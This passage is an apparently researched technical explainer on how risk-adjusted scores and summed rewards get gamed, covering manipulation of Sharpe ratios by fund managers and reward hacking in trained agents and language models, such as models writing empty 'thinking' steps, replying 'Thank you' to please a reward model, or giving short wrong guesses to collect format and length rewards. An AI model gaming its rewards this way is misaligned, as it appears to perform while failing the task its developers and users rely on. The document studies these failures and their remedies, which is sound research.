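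In the three-month example, the adjustment multiplies the reported ratio by 0.58, which restores its true value. But serial correlation can have other causes, such as a strategy whose results really do come in runs, so a high value is a reason to investigate but not proof of smoothing. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by valuing everything on fixed dates at prices that the agent and its developer don't control. Measuring over longer intervals also helps, because spreading a return over three months makes little difference to an annual figure.

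### Adjusting the risk to the record so far

An investor can also game the Sharpe ratio by adjusting risk in response to past results. Suppose a fund follows a market with an average return of 1 percent a month and a standard deviation of 4 percent. In the first half of the year it is lucky and averages 3 percent, with the same standard deviation. If it keeps the same amount in the market for the second half, its monthly Sharpe ratio for the year should be about 0.49. If it halves that amount, the ratio should be about 0.51, because the lucky months then have more influence on the result.

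After a bad start, the manager has the opposite incentive. If the fund averaged −1 percent in the first half, its ratio for the year should be about 0 if it changes nothing. Borrowing to triple its investment should raise the ratio to about 0.11, even though it also raises the standard deviation of second-half returns to 12 percent. In either case, the manager knows nothing more about the market.

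Alcock, Glascock and Steiner (2012), in *Manipulation in U.S. REIT Investment Performance Evaluation*, looked for manipulation among American real estate investment trusts, which own property and face strict regulation. They found evidence consistent with managers manipulating performance measures, possibly by changing how much they borrowed. Manipulation seemed more common where the trusts' property sector was more competitive. The evidence is indirect, since managers may also have ordinary business reasons to change their borrowing.

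### A measure that resists manipulation

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can have a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive. They then worked out what a measure would have to look like to resist it. Their manipulation-proof performance measure is

Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{(1/T) Σ [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + r)]^(1 − ρ)}

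where rₜ is the return in period t, r is the risk-free return for a period of the same length, T is the number of periods, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The parameter ρ determines how heavily losses and variability count against the investor. Θ is the steady annual return above the risk-free rate that would earn the same score as the actual record.

The measure can be applied to agents A and B by treating their gains as percentages of their capital. With ρ = 3, a risk-free return of 0 and a period as the unit of time, A scores 1.49 percent per period and B scores 0.93. When returns are small, the measure is roughly the mean minus ρ/2 times the variance, so it rewards steadiness much like the failed formula in the example of 1 and 11. But it never rewards an agent for discarding a gain. If B discarded everything above 10 percent in its best period, its score would fall from 0.93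 to 0.04.

The measure's mathematical form makes it resistant to the earlier tricks. It is monotone, so a higher return in any period raises the score. It is also concave, so each further gain counts for less than the one before, and adding a gamble with an average return of zero lowers the expected score. Each period enters the sum separately, which removes the incentive to change the amount of risk after a lucky or unlucky start. Raising the returns to a power, rather than using some other concave curve, keeps the measure consistent with market prices when investors hold a benchmark such as the overall stock market.

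The user chooses ρ so that someone without special information can't expect to do better than by holding the benchmark. For stock markets, this usually gives a value between 2 and 4. The choice affects the ranking, as an explicit weight does, and B would beat A if ρ were below about 0.4. Tests of AI agents outside finance usually have no such benchmark, so evaluators have no comparable way to choose ρ. The measure also requires returns on capital, which have no obvious equivalent when a task is scored pass or fail. If ρ is greater than 1, an agent that loses all its capital even once scores minus infinity.

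The protection applies to the average score over many possible records, so a single record can still mislead. Since a return can't be below −100 percent, the earlier bet has to be scaled down, for example to a gain of 0.5 percent with probability 0.99 and a loss of 75 percent otherwise. With ρ = 3, this bet is worth −6.6 percent per period. But it has a 60 percent chance of going 50 periods without a loss, in which case it scores 0.5 percent. The bet does badly on average because the records that include the loss get terrible scores. In a contest where only first place counts, however, a terrible score is no worse for the entrant than a mediocre one.

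The measure also cannot correct false data. The fund whose true returns alternate between 6 and −4 percent scores 0.63 percent a month. If it reports 1 percent every month instead, its score rises to 1.00 percent.

Paying people according to a measure brings back problems that the measure avoids. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no special skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance and capture a sizable part of the fees intended for skilled managers. This is true even if the client delays payment, takes back bonuses after losses, or imposes penalties.

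Suppose, for example, that a manager makes the bet that gains 1 or loses 150, and receives 20 percent of the gains after 50 periods but nothing if a loss has occurred. The manager has a 60 percent chance of earning a fee of 10, or about 6 on average, while the client loses an average of about 25 before fees. The client could make the bet unprofitable for the manager by charging a penalty of more than 15 after any loss. But a skilled manager can also have a loss, and might refuse the job on those terms.

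## What does an agent learn when risk and stability enter its reward?

Fund managers game risk-adjusted scores on purpose, but an agent can learn similar tricks in training if developers use such a score as its reward. It may learn to refuse gains or stop acting altogether.

Developers first face a technical problem. Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward after each step and push the policy to raise the sum, called the return. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition:

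Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward for a step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Total gain fits this form because each period's gain can be the reward for that period, but drawdown does not fit because the effect of a loss depends on earlier gains and losses. Losing one more point in the second period would have raised agent B's maximum drawdown from 6 to 7, while losing one more in the eighth would not have changed it.

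If a developer gives the agent its whole score at the end, the agent gets one number for hundreds of decisions and little indication of which ones mattered. For drawdown, the developer can avoid this by subtracting from each period's gain any increase in the largest fall so far. For B, these subtractions are 2, 1, 0 and 3 in the first four periods and 0 afterwards, which add up to its largest fall, 6. The agent also needs to see its running total, its peak and its largest fall so far, since they determine how much the next loss will reduce its reward.

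The variance of the total is harder to build into the reward because it depends on how totals differ across runs. A final total of 10 could come from an agent that always gets 10 or from one that usually gets 0, and data from that run alone can't show which.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

An early solution measures variation between the periods of one run instead. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, presented it in 1998. Their method keeps two running averages, u for the returns and v for the squared returns, and updates both after each period:

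uₜ = uₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ − uₜ₋₁)

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ² − vₜ₋₁)

The small number η sets how quickly old returns fade. The variance is v − u², so the Sharpe ratio, leaving out the risk-free rate, is u/√(v − u²). The reward for a period is the effect of its return on this ratio. For small η, the change in the ratio is approximately η times

Dₜ = [v(Rₜ − u) − ½u(Rₜ² − v)]/(v − u²)^(3/2)

where u and v are the averages before the period. Dₜ is the differential Sharpe ratio, and the agent receives it after every step.

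Agent A, for example, has an average gain of 1.5 and an average squared gain of 2.5, so its reward would depend on its next gain as follows.

| Next gain | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −15 | −1 | 1.67 | 1 | −9 | −2,991 |

The reward is highest when the gain equals v/u, here 1.67, and falls as the gain rises further. A gain of 3 gets a lower reward than a gain of 1, and a gain of 24 gets the same reward as a loss of about 20.7.

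*Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca, 2021) rejects the differential Sharpe ratio for this reason and uses a quadratic utility instead. A simple version of such a reward is R − (λ/2)(R − u)², which peaks at R = u + 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the peak for agent A would be at 11.5. A smaller λ can move the peak beyond any likely gain, but it also weakens the penalty for losses. The paper's trading agent had a compound return of 9.3 percent after costs over a seven-year test. Its inputs and learning method also differed from those in earlier work, so the result doesn't show how much the new reward helped.

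Moody and Saffell tested their method on monthly data for the S&P 500 index and Treasury bills. For each year from 1970 to 1994, they trained the system on the previous 20 years, with trading costs of 0.5 percent. Trading by majority vote of 30 trained systems produced an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a rival learning method and 0.34 for buying and holding the index. Much of the advantage came from avoiding large losses, such as those of 1974 and 1987.

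Moody and Saffell call the improvement statistically significant, but their confidence intervals reflect differences between training runs, all tested on the same 25 years of prices. A Sharpe ratio estimated from 25 years of data has a standard error of about 0.2. The system was also trained to maximise something close to the Sharpe ratio, though it beat the index on accumulated wealth too. Their later paper, *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement* (2001), is named after this approach, which adjusts the trading rule directly without first learning to estimate the value of each situation.

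### Why today's best plan can be wrong tomorrow

A developer who wants similar totals from one run to the next has to penalise the variance of the total itself. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) illustrates the effect on planning with a two-step example. In the first step, the agent gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second, it can choose either 0 or 1. If the total must not vary at all, the best plan is to choose 1 after getting 0 and 0 after getting 1, for a total of 1 every time. Always choosing 1 would give a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse. The limit on variance therefore makes the agent refuse a free gain, much as a variance penalty rewards an agent for throwing a gain away.

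The agent also has a reason to abandon this plan halfway. Suppose its score is the mean minus three times the variance. Before the first step, the plan scores 1, while always taking 1 scores 0.75. But once the agent has received 1, taking another 1 adds to its total without uncertainty. If it recalculates then, it takes the extra 1 and so follows the policy it ranked lower at the start.

This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to remain optimal at every later step. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this principle to estimate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may even seek losses later to keep the variance small.

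They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. The proof builds a decision problem from an old puzzle, in which one must determine whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. With probability one half, the agent's run ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent chooses whether to add or subtract each number in the list. Its total has no variance only if these longer runs also end at 0, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Determining whether a perfectly consistent policy exists is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

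The result is about solving the hardest cases exactly, so a learning algorithm may still find a good policy. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give methods that work when the rewards are small whole numbers and the agent can remember its total reward so far. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found no efficient existing approach to the mean and variance of accumulated rewards, and proposed a new algorithm.

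One way around the difficulty is to assign a value to each possible total reward, with each further gain adding less value than the one before, and to maximise the average value. Bellman's principle then holds again, as long as the agent keeps track of its total so far. If a higher total always has a higher value, the agent also has no reason to refuse a gain.

Another option is conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst runs. If that share is 5 percent, the agent learns directly from only one run in twenty, and its behaviour in good runs can go untrained. Suppose half of all runs lose 10 whatever the agent does, and in the other half it can accept a sure gain of 1 or bet 5 on a coin toss. With a share of 50 percent, only the losing half counts, so the reward is the same for both choices. An agent that applied the same measure after reaching the good half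 would refuse the bet. Conditional value at risk can therefore rank the same choices differently before and during a run. Borrageiro and colleagues mention methods for "time-consistent" risk measures, which avoid this problem.

### When doing nothing is the best policy

Suppose each unit of an investment has an average return of 0.1 and a variance of 1. An agent that holds x units has an average return of 0.1x and a variance of x², because doubling the position doubles every gain and loss. If the reward is

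0.1x − x²

the best position is x = 0.05, where the reward is 0.0025. Any fixed trading cost above 0.0025 makes every position worse than none, so an agent that learns perfectly will stop trading. Yet holding one full unit would earn 0.1 on average, 40 times that cost.

With a penalty weight w, the reward becomes 0.1x − wx² and its highest value is 0.0025/w. If a trade has a fixed cost of 0.01, the agent trades only when w is below 0.25. A cost proportional to the position reduces the return on each unit, so the agent holds less, but it still trades as long as the cost per unit is below 0.1. Moody and Saffell, who charged a proportional cost, note that it discourages excessive trading.

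A change of units can also stop an agent from trading. If the developer records returns in percent instead of as fractions, the mean becomes 100 times as large, but the variance becomes 10,000 times as large. With the same penalty weight, the variance penalty is then 100 times as large relative to the mean return.

An agent may also learn to avoid trading before it has learned anything useful. Early in training its trades are close to random, so they earn about nothing on average but still incur trading costs and the variance penalty. Taking smaller positions therefore raises the reward immediately. Once the agent hardly trades, it can no longer learn from its rewards whether better trades would have been profitable.

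A consistency score won't reveal that an agent is wrong to stay inactive, as TraderBench showed with models that were probably passive. To check, the developer can retrain the agent with a smaller penalty. If the retrained agent trades profitably on new data, the penalty was too strong. If it loses money, inaction may have been the right choice.

The costs in the simulation matter for the same reason. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) reviewed 167 publications and found that models often treat transaction costs as fixed and assume every order goes through. An agent that learns to trade under these assumptions might do better in a real market by not trading.

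### Do several rewards protect a trading agent?

Some developers combine several measures in the reward so that an agent can't succeed by exploiting just one. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh trained a stock-trading agent this way (*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, 2025). Wang, Guan and colleagues did the same with a language model that trades cryptocurrencies (*Meta-Learning Reinforcement Learning for Crypto-Return Prediction*, 2025). The model proposes trades, judges them and judges its own judgments, without human feedback.

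| | Srivastava and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Annual return, downside deviation, lead over a benchmark divided by beta, Treynor ratio | Return after fees, contribution to the Sharpe ratio, drawdown, liquidity, agreement with news sentiment |
| Weights | Grid search; chosen values not reported | Set by a small neural network |
| Test | Mostly single stocks, including Netflix in the 2022 downturn | Bitcoin, Ether and Solana, in periods between January and June 2025 |
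| Results | On Nvidia, a peak profit of 42% and a drawdown of 8%, against 38% and up to 15% for other strategies | Returns of 42%, 4.5% and −8% in "bull", "sideways" and "bear" markets, against 35%, 0.5% and −12% for the best rival |
| Test measures that overlap with the reward | Annual return, Sortino ratio | Total and daily return, Sharpe ratio |

Both papers claim that combining measures reduces or prevents reward hacking, but neither compares its agent with one trained on a single component, so the results can't show whether the combination helped. Several of the test measures were also part of the reward, which makes good scores on them weak evidence against hacking. The drawdown that Srivastava and colleagues report is more informative because their reward doesn't include it directly.

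The results have other weaknesses. Peak profit measures only the best moment in a record, so it favours a spike. For Broadcom, Srivastava and colleagues report an annual return of 36.4 percent, but they compare it with the historical average of the S&P 500 rather than the return from holding Broadcom. In the cryptocurrency study, the table of test periods labels a 36 percent rise in Bitcoin as bearish and a 19 percent fall as bullish. The dates for each type of market also differ from coin to coin, so it is unclear how one portfolio could have a single "bear" return.

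The formulas give reasons to doubt the claim. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and Srivastava and colleagues divide two of their four components by it. An agent that puts 1 percent of its money into the benchmark and keeps the rest in cash has a beta of 0.01. If the benchmark falls, the agent's lead over it, divided by beta, is 99 times the benchmark's average loss. With 0.1 percent invested, the result is 999 times that loss. The paper's argument that the reward stays bounded assumes a beta of at least about 0.3, but its agent can choose a neutral position.

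Short selling, which earns money when prices fall, creates another problem because it can give a profitable agent the same Treynor ratio as a losing one. If the risk-free rate is 0, an agent that gains 10 percent with a beta of −1 has a ratio of −0.1, and so does an agent that loses 10 percent with a beta of 1.

Several of the language model's reward channels could favour the same bad policy of holding only cash. With no trades, the model would have no drawdown and would presumably qualify for the liquidity bonus, since it would cause no adverse price movements. It could also earn the sentiment reward by matching the tone of the news in its written reasons. The returns that Wang and colleagues report suggest that their model did trade, but having several reward channels wouldn't by itself have kept it trading.

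### Replacing the sum with a maximum or a minimum

In two other cases, developers removed an exploit by changing how they combined rewards over time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in a factory robot's collision avoidance by training a simulated worker to make the robot hit it. While the robot was moving, the worker received a reward between 0 and 1 that grew as the distance between them shrank. A collision gave a reward between 100 and 200 but ended the run.

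Under the usual sum of rewards, the worker often learned to collect near misses. It walked in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, stepped aside to let the robot restart, and repeated this until time ran out. Ending a run when the worker stayed too long in the stopping zone only partly solved the problem.

Huck and colleagues then changed the reward to the highest risk value of each run, given only at the end. They found no further cases of the exploit, and average computing time fell by 19 to 61 percent, depending on the set-up. The worker caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 when the reward was the sum, but the variety of collisions hardly changed. Huck and colleagues studied only one robot and don't claim the finding holds generally.

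Language models have learned a similar exploit from process reward models, which score each step of an answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that models trained on such scores produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. Clipping the scores and using differences between them kept the total bounded and reduced the problem.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced the problem to the usual way of crediting a step, which adds all later scores to the step's own. They instead gave every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one that lowest score as its credit, and gave later steps no credit. The table applies both rules to an invented answer whose third step is wrong.

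| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, even the wrong step gets positive credit because of the step after it. A model can also raise its total by adding steps that score well, whereas an extra step can never raise the minimum score. In the experiments, a model trained on the sum learned to write "thinking" steps without solving the problem.

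Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps. The paper gives the average for this model as 49.3, but the five scores it lists average 48.3, the same as for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct.

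The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not end it. At training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the reward model scored these replies highly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits the minimum with suppressing reward hacking, which overstates its effect given this failure. Cheng and colleagues attribute the empty replies to the reward model, which can't detect that a reply is complete. The minimum may also encourage such short replies, because each further step in a reply is another chance of a low score.

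Training was stable when they also checked the final answers for a tenth of the problems. The average score rose to 53.3, but nearly all of the gain over the other two versions came from the 40-problem AMC23 test. On the other four tests, the three versions averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. All these scores come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they include some luck from picking the highest result.

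The right rule depends on how the steps of a task affect its result. A safety tester needs to find only one dangerous situation, so the maximum risk is the right measure. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, which is a reason to use the minimum score. A trader's gains and losses add up, so a sum suits trading. If a developer rewarded a trader only for its best period, agent B's 24 would beat anything agent A did. If the reward used the worst period instead, an agent that never traded would score 0 and beat every agent that had a losing period.

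Even for mathematics, using the minimum score is too strict if a model can repair its mistakes. An answer that makes an error and then corrects it may be entirely right, but its lowest score could be as bad as if the error had been left in. Cheng and colleagues note that backtracking and checking improve reasoning, so a reward model used with the minimum should not mark down errors that the answer later corrects.

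## Why can a sum of valid rewards train a language model to fail its task?

Developers who train language models often add several rewards together, for example one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for keeping the answer short. Even when each reward is accurate, the model can get worse at its task, because the sum doesn't show which rewards an answer earned.

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a program gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

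Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO avoids this extra computation by using the group's mean instead. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

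Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and gets one point each for correctness, format and length.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Length | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

The only correct answer has an advantage of 0, so training on the sum doesn't reinforce it. The sum most strongly reinforces answer 2, which is wrong but short and well formatted. Answers 1 and 3 both have a sum of 1, so the algorithm gives them the same advantage.

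An answer that earns all three points scores highest, so the sum doesn't inherently favour wrong answers. But on hard problems the model may not be able to write such an answer reliably. If a full solution is correct 60 percent of the time and meets each of the format and length requirements 70 percent of the time, it earns 2.0 points on average. A quick guess that always meets both requirements but is correct 10 percent of the time earns 2.1.

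### Higher reward, lower accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this in training in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems, with eight answers per group and equal weights for correctness, format and length. To earn the format reward, an answer had to consist of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward was 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where the software cut the answer off.

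Between training steps 35 and 40, the average sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the share of correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards combined must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The answers became much shorter, and soon most were wrong but well formatted and within the limit.

The model stopped working the problems out even though the limit of 2,800 tokens left plenty of room to do so. A solution that reaches the limit loses the length reward, and it also loses the format reward because it never closes its answer block. Finishing in time is therefore rewarded twice, much as return counted twice in StockBench. In all four trained versions of the model in the table below, the average format and length scores are less than one point apart.

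The shift is hard to reverse because correct answers become too rare to learn from. If every answer had the same chance of being correct, the share of groups with no correct answer would have risen from 9 to 47 percent during those five steps. In such a group, only the rewards for format and length can differ between answers.

The table gives the trained models' average scores on three sets of competition problems. DRBO, an earlier method, changes the reward weights during training. One version gives more weight to the rewards that are improving fastest, and the other to those that are lowest. AMRP, Yuan and colleagues' method, also adapts the weights.

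| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | "Overall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, fastest-improving | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| DRBO, lowest | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points. Yet its score in the "Overall" column, a plain average of the other three, is well above AMRP's. That average uses the same three criteria and the same equal weights as the training reward, so training succeeded by the measure the model was trained on. The ranking depends on the weights, and AMRP scores higher than equal-weight training only if a point of accuracy counts for at least 2.1 points of format or length.

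Equal weights don't always do this much damage. DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 8.49 to 15.87 with equal weights and to 18.60 with AMRP. In a third experiment, the rewards were a learned model's ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Equal weights worked almost as well as AMRP, averaging 78.92 for Qwen compared with AMRP's 79.50. Equal weights are riskiest when a model can earn the easy rewards without the hard one.

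In another example, Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for supporting the text with citations. The correct answer to one question was Rob Davies, who was named in a retrieved passage. The model cited the right document and wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, but never mentioned Davies.

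### Weights that follow the weakest reward

AMRP, short for Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights during training. For each reward i it keeps a running average μᵢ, a standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the average, Δᵢ. It then multiplies three factors:

Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus[kₛ(μ̄ − μᵢ)]

Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + λσᵢ/(μᵢ + ε)

Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−kₚΔᵢ)

Softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The term μ̄ is the average of the μᵢ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A reward therefore gains weight if it is below the others, if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. With K rewards, the weight of reward i is K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ divided by the sum of SⱼVⱼPⱼ over all rewards j, so the weights average 1.

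Suppose the running averages equal the equal-weight run's values at step 40, which were 0.09 for accuracy and about 0.94 each for format and length. With the settings Yuan and colleagues used for maths (kₛ = kₚ = 5, λ = 1) and no recent change in any average, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and format and length about 0.06 each. A correct answer that misses the format and length requirements now earns 2.87, while a wrong answer that meets both earns 0.13.

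The method gains 23 points of accuracy over equal weights, but less than 5 over the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues report single training runs, and their published parameter setting had the highest average accuracy of the twelve they tried. The median setting reached 57.6, and two ended slightly below the untrained model, but all twelve beat equal weights and both versions of DRBO. The hardest test has only 30 different problems. They repeated each one 32 times, but at temperature 0, so the repeats add little information.

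The largest reported gain should be read with some caution. On one of the citation tests, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score was 21.67 before training, 14.83 after training with equal weights, and 65.33 after training with AMRP. Qwen3-4B's score on the same test rose only from 22.17 to 23.50. The program that measured correctness also supplied the training reward, so Llama may partly have learned what that program scores as correct.

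### Why the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to explain how an easy reward can displace a hard one. The model has a main reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. For a given prompt, the policy chooses between a quick guess, a full solution and a useless answer that earns nothing. The table gives the chances of each outcome for the quick guess and the full solution.

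| | Both rewards | Main only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Full solution | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The number η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ is the chance that a full solution is correct when it doesn't earn both. The aggregation rule f is symmetric if it treats the two rewards alike, so that f(1,0), the value of earning only the main reward, equals f(0,1). The guess's average reward then exceeds the full solution's by

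(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

The guess and the full solution earn both rewards equally often, so those cases cancel out. In the remaining cases, the guess always earns one reward, but the full solution earns one only with probability ρ. The guess's expected reward is therefore higher by the probability that the full solution earns nothing, multiplied by the value of a single reward.

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the full solution is correct 91 percent of the time and short 10 percent of the time, for an average reward of 1.01. The guess is correct 10 percent of the time and always short, for an average reward of 1.10. The guess therefore earns 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 more on average.

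Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then moves towards always guessing, whatever the policy did at the start. The proof covers every symmetric rule under which one reward is worth more than none and an additional reward never lowers the score, provided η and ρ are below 1. In one calculation with the numbers above, the policy started by giving full solutions 45 percent of the time and guessing 5 percent of the time. GRPO at first increased the share of full solutions, so a developer who stopped early would have seen only improvement. That share later fell towards zero, and guesses passed 99 percent only after about 10,000 updates.

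Whether guessing is a failure depends on what the developer wants. If correctness is worth w and brevity v, the full solution is better whenever ρw is greater than v. With ρ = 0.9, a user who valued brevity at 95 percent of correctness would be better off with the guesses.

The proof describes average updates on a single prompt, without the randomness of real training. It also assumes that the policy has no answer that is reliably both correct and short. A policy that could learn to write such an answer would earn nearly 2 points, and the sum would favour it. The theorem therefore applies to tasks where one answer seldom earns both rewards, or where the language model hasn't yet found a way to earn both.

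### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the auxiliary reward only to answers that earn the main one. With two rewards the formula is

main × (1 + λ × auxiliary)/(1 + λ)

If λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, a correct but long answer scores 0.5, and a correct, short answer scores 1. In the numerical example, the full solution now averages 0.505 and the guess 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that, with this reward, GRPO moves the model towards full solutions for any positive λ, as long as those solutions sometimes succeed (ρ > 0) and η is below 1.

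To choose the main reward, or anchor, they first train the model for 300 steps on each reward separately. They measure how far each trial moved the model from its original behaviour by averaging the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the tokens it writes. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor, because exploiting a loophole usually means producing text that the original model would almost never have written. Correctness was the anchor in every experiment, and on maths the auxiliary rewards moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did.

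Little movement doesn't prove that a reward is important. If the model already earns a reward almost every time, training would have little to change, so the test might select that reward. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the trials and use the gate directly.

The maths experiments trained each model for 500 steps and tested it on 1,498 new problems. The auxiliary reward went to answers under 200 tokens in one setting and to any negative answer in the other, which imitated a faulty grader. Only about 5 percent of the correct answers are negative. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, including pass@4 (at least one correct answer in four attempts).

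| Training reward | pass@4 with brevity reward | Average tokens with brevity reward | pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
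| Each reward normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

When the brevity and correctness rewards were added with equal weight, the model learned to write only a nine-token guess. TAG kept most of the accuracy, and its answers were 44 percent shorter than those from training on correctness alone. The shorter answers still lowered pass@4 by 5 points, and by 3 points on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

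The guessing model is consistent. It is right in 20.7 percent of single attempts, and allowing four attempts per problem raises the share it gets right at least once to only 22.0 percent. It would presumably score highly under a majority-vote reward, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own other answers.

The untrained model scored only 0.076, but its answers averaged 497 tokens when the limit was 512, so the limit probably cut many of them off. The model that guesses scored higher, at 0.220. "Correlated Proxies" counts a result as reward hacking only if the trained policy does worse than a chosen comparison policy, so the guessing would not count if the untrained model is the comparison. The negative-answer setting meets the definition even with that comparison, because training on the sum raised the share of negative answers to practically 100 percent and lowered pass@4 below its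 starting point.

Li and colleagues found the same failure in programming, where the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran quickly. When this reward required a running time under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could achieve, Qwen3-1.7B trained on the sum solved none of the 185 test problems. Trained with TAG, it solved 33.5 percent, about the same as when trained on correctness alone. With a more realistic limit of 60 milliseconds, models trained with TAG wrote programs that ran about 11 to 14 percent faster than those of models trained only on correctness, with no loss in pass@4.

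### Why lower weights and constraints often fail

Giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight instead of gating it has a limited effect with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight. Suppose none of four answers to a hard problem is correct and only one is short. If the reward for brevity is w, the four rewards are w, 0, 0 and 0, and the short answer's advantage is 1.73 whether w is 1 or 0.001.

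On easier problems the smaller weight helps, because correct answers in the group then get a higher reward. In the mathematical model with incompatible rewards (η = 0), any weight below that of the main reward is safe when ρ = 0.9, but even a weight of one thousandth is too large when ρ = 0.3 and the policy already leans towards guessing. Real training data contains problems of both kinds.

A weight of 0.1 protected Qwen3-4B from the negative-answer reward but not from the brevity reward. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave almost entirely negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights only delayed this change, and the share of correct answers ended at 2 to 3 percent, compared with 31 percent for TAG.

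Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Accuracy reached 45.92, higher than with equal weights but still 10 points below the untrained model's. With these weights, a correct answer that misses both other requirements scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that meets both. A larger weight for accuracy might therefore have worked better.

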